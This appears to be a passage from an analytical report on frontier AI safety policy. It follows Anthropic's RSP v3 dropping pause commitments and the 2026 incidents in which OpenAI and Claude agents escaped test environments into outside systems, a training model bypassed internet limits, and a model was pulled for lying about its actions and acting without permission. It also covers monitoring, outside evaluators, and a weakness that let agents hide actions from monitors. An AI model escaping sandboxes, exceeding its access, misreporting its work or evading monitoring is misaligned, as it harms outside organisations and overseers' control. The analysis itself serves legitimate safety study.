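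One of the first Roadmap goals was to launch research projects on unusually strong information security. On 2 April, less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The original goal cannot have put much pressure on the company, since it only required starting the projects.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the new policy. First, its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and stronger models were available before such trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve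 alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Only the trouble with the tests was clearly something Anthropic learned later. The company says it knew from the start that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone. It says it had hoped governments would be coordinating by then, but that hope failed gradually.

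Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the drafting of version 3.0, agrees that the lack of regulation was not new. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old design was flawed. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next important thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required a halt or slowdown, potentially for years, and some competitors would have seen this as an opportunity. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

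This is a serious objection to the old policy. If one test result would stop a company's main work, the people who interpret the test have a reason to prefer the other result. But Anthropic could have addressed this by giving the judgement to outsiders who would lose nothing from a halt. Instead, it removed the requirement to halt immediately, while its outside reviews were still pilots.

Karnofsky also describes how a fixed commitment can cause a company to lose touch with its risks. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. He worries that the company therefore neglected duller security work that would have protected it against many threats. If he is right, a company could drift in Johnson's sense by keeping a promise exactly, much as a firm can drift while carrying out its plan.

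Anthropic was more open about competition when it spoke to journalists. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because Anthropic cited both competition and new information about safety, the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed does not settle the case.

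### The critics' case

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. The critic argues that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter says people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But in the post itself, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

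His other defence is that such policies always allowed exceptions. METR's original proposal let a developer continue in some cases if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But the developer was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps part of this idea by requiring Anthropic, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, to explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. However, the new policy doesn't promise a pause, so continuing is no longer an exception to a commitment.

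Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic needed to use the exception. He decided against it partly because other developers would learn from a last-minute change that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics drew much the same lesson even though Anthropic made the change early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

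In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the case made by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who warned in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher also points to the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published just before California's law took effect. That framework is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic never offered its most detailed promises for legal enforcement.

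Anthropic was not the only developer to retreat. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public information. They said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

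The index is clearly slanted, because its reviewers included prominent researchers and advocates who already had strong concerns about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and one of them, Mistral, objected that the method penalised companies that release their models openly. But anyone can check the finding about pause commitments against the published frameworks, so it depends less on the reviewers' views than the grades do. That four developers moved in the same direction suggests they were under a shared pressure, though they could also have each concluded that their earlier promises were too rigid.

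The grades also show that a weaker pause commitment is only part of a company's record. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Anthropic still came first, with a C+.

### An open decision with a less visible history

Version 3.0 doesn't fit the description of drift, in which a commitment is supposed to disappear without any single decision to abandon it. Anthropic announced the new version, and the person who led the drafting defended it at length under his own name, so a board or regulator that wanted to object knew what to object to and whom to ask.

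Karnofsky calls the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the policy. The official announcement is less direct about this. It explains why acting alone is difficult and contrasts the new goals with "hard commitments", but does not use the word "pause".

Earlier revisions had also left less to abandon. The October 2024 version had already weakened the general promise to pause and widened the exception for emergencies. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on that version, notes that it also replaced the old policy's term "containment" with the narrower "security". Containment had covered the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems as well as the risk of theft.

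Few people seem to have noticed that the general promise had changed. When version 3.0 came out sixteen months later, Firstpost reported that Anthropic would no longer keep its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". That is close to the 2023 wording, much of which was already gone.

This resembles Intel's exit from memory chips, where the leaders formally decided to leave after smaller decisions had already shrunk the business. But Anthropic could have written version 3.0 without the revisions of 2024, dropping the original promise in one step for the same reasons. The earlier changes mainly affected outsiders, who might have started the argument sooner if they had known about them.

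In Johnson's terms, version 3.0 looks like a change of strategy within existing beliefs. Karnofsky says his idea of these policies never included responsible companies slowing down when others would not. The new policy fits that belief better than the old one did. Unlike the managers Johnson studied, Karnofsky states the belief openly, gives his reasons and says when he might change his mind. He can imagine a future in which Anthropic's best option would be to stop alone to raise the alarm.

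### The incidents of summer 2026

Five months after Anthropic's decision, the industry faced something closer to the kind of crisis Johnson describes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had also escaped test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. None of the outside organisations had authorised the access.

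The incident exposed drift at OpenAI of the kind Johnson describes. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, because it thought these were the riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools. Its strictest written rule about development applied only to models at the highest level in its framework, "Critical". It reported a possible Critical model in August, after a different unreleased model had already been involved in the breach. This gap could open without anyone weakening a commitment, because the models in the laboratory had become more dangerous while the safeguards still reflected older assumptions about where the danger lay.

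The delay in noticing mattered. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI designed the system after the incident, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would catch a different one. But the replay does suggest that there were warning signs that OpenAI had not been watching for.

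After the breach, OpenAI first paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, following a test, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines this as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until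 the safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

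The new precautions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet, although the company had assumed in its safety case that it could not. A person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

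That pause ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, puts the length of the pause at eleven days and reports that by November OpenAI also had a central control that could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

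At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was dishonest about what it had done more often than its predecessor, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later products.

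### How far the responses went

Most of what the developers did in the second half of 2026 belongs near the beginning of Johnson's sequence, in which firms start by tightening controls and end by changing their beliefs.

| Response | Place in Johnson's sequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in research and training | Tighter controls | Work resumed after the company had strengthened its test environments and monitoring |
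| Anthropic's halted evaluations and paused training environments | Tighter controls | The company suspended particular risky activities |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter controls | OpenAI applied its standards to one product and planned to reuse the underlying model |
| Outside evaluators with access to the companies | Change within existing beliefs | Outsiders see more, but the companies still decide whom to admit and on what terms |
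| Safety documentation before training can continue | Possibly a change of beliefs | OpenAI began to treat training, and not only release, as something it had to justify |

The last row is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A developer that followed this rule would have to show that continuing was safe enough, which reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced.

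OpenAI had not fully adopted that position. It called a complete safety case an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice. Its 2025 framework had already recognised that development could be dangerous, though only at the Critical level. OpenAI changed a narrower belief, that ordinary training runs were safe as long as it kept the model in a restricted environment.

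OpenAI still holds the broader belief that it should keep building more capable models and manage the risks as it goes. It expects its models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. This may turn out to be right, but Johnson's theory would also predict that a firm good at building powerful models would look to them for the remedy.

The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could show whether the change is lasting. In August, Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had described the rewrite as part of a broader tightening and not solely a response to the breach. OpenAI's post of 18 November gives the reasoning behind the new rules, saying that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. As employees and then customers give the model more access, the company relies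 more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

The post is less firm about who decides. It says that OpenAI's internal advisory group "may", rather than "must", review the company's judgements. It also mostly describes current practice, which OpenAI could change with less formality than its published framework. California requires the company to justify every material change to that framework.

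CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October OpenAI reorganised a separate document, its Model Spec, around five values. The Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully meet the new description. The change may matter for safety, but it doesn't set out when the company should stop training.

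### Costly delays and the question of timing

OpenAI's delays are good evidence that a safety commitment can still slow a developer down. Its new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, presents the August pause as keeping an existing commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety.

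But OpenAI had read its commitments more narrowly before the breach. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

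In August the same company, under the same framework, accepted an expensive restriction because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February it had released a model despite that kind of uncertainty. The Hugging Face breach came between the two decisions and probably explains part of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because Astra was a more capable model and the Critical level calls for stricter treatment than the High level.

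The cancelled release is better evidence that a developer can act before anyone outside the company is harmed, since internal tests revealed the problem. But it is weaker evidence that written commitments affect decisions. Jain's reasons were about honesty and permission, not a threshold in the framework. Altman described the decision as a normal business one, because the model would not have been good for users. A company with no safety framework might also withhold a product that misleads its customers.

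Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two pauses in training are a partial counterexample, but one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, which may not count as significant, and both followed actual failures. The summer's events fit his argument about ambiguous tests better. He had expected governments to dismiss a unilateral pause as a false alarm if the evidence was unclear. A real breach was easier to understand, and by the end of September six companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to accept outside auditors.

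### Outsiders inside the companies

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders brought in to correct drift in ordinary firms had a mixed record, and those without allies often left before they achieved much. Evaluators have a different source of influence, because they can tell the public what the company has overlooked.

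Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, though the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that other evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* links this directly to Amodei's essay, but the move was not purely a response to the summer's events. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company had been building its outside evaluation system since the previous year, and that METR had already reviewed several of its Risk Reports.

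METR was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Its team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories like these, but it cannot veto publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At the lowest level, an evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

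OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators do not have an employee's access. OpenAI gives them the materials it thinks each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers.

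Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI are also narrower than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects confidential conversations, but much of what an organisation has come to accept as normal may come up only in conversation.

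An earlier pilot suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
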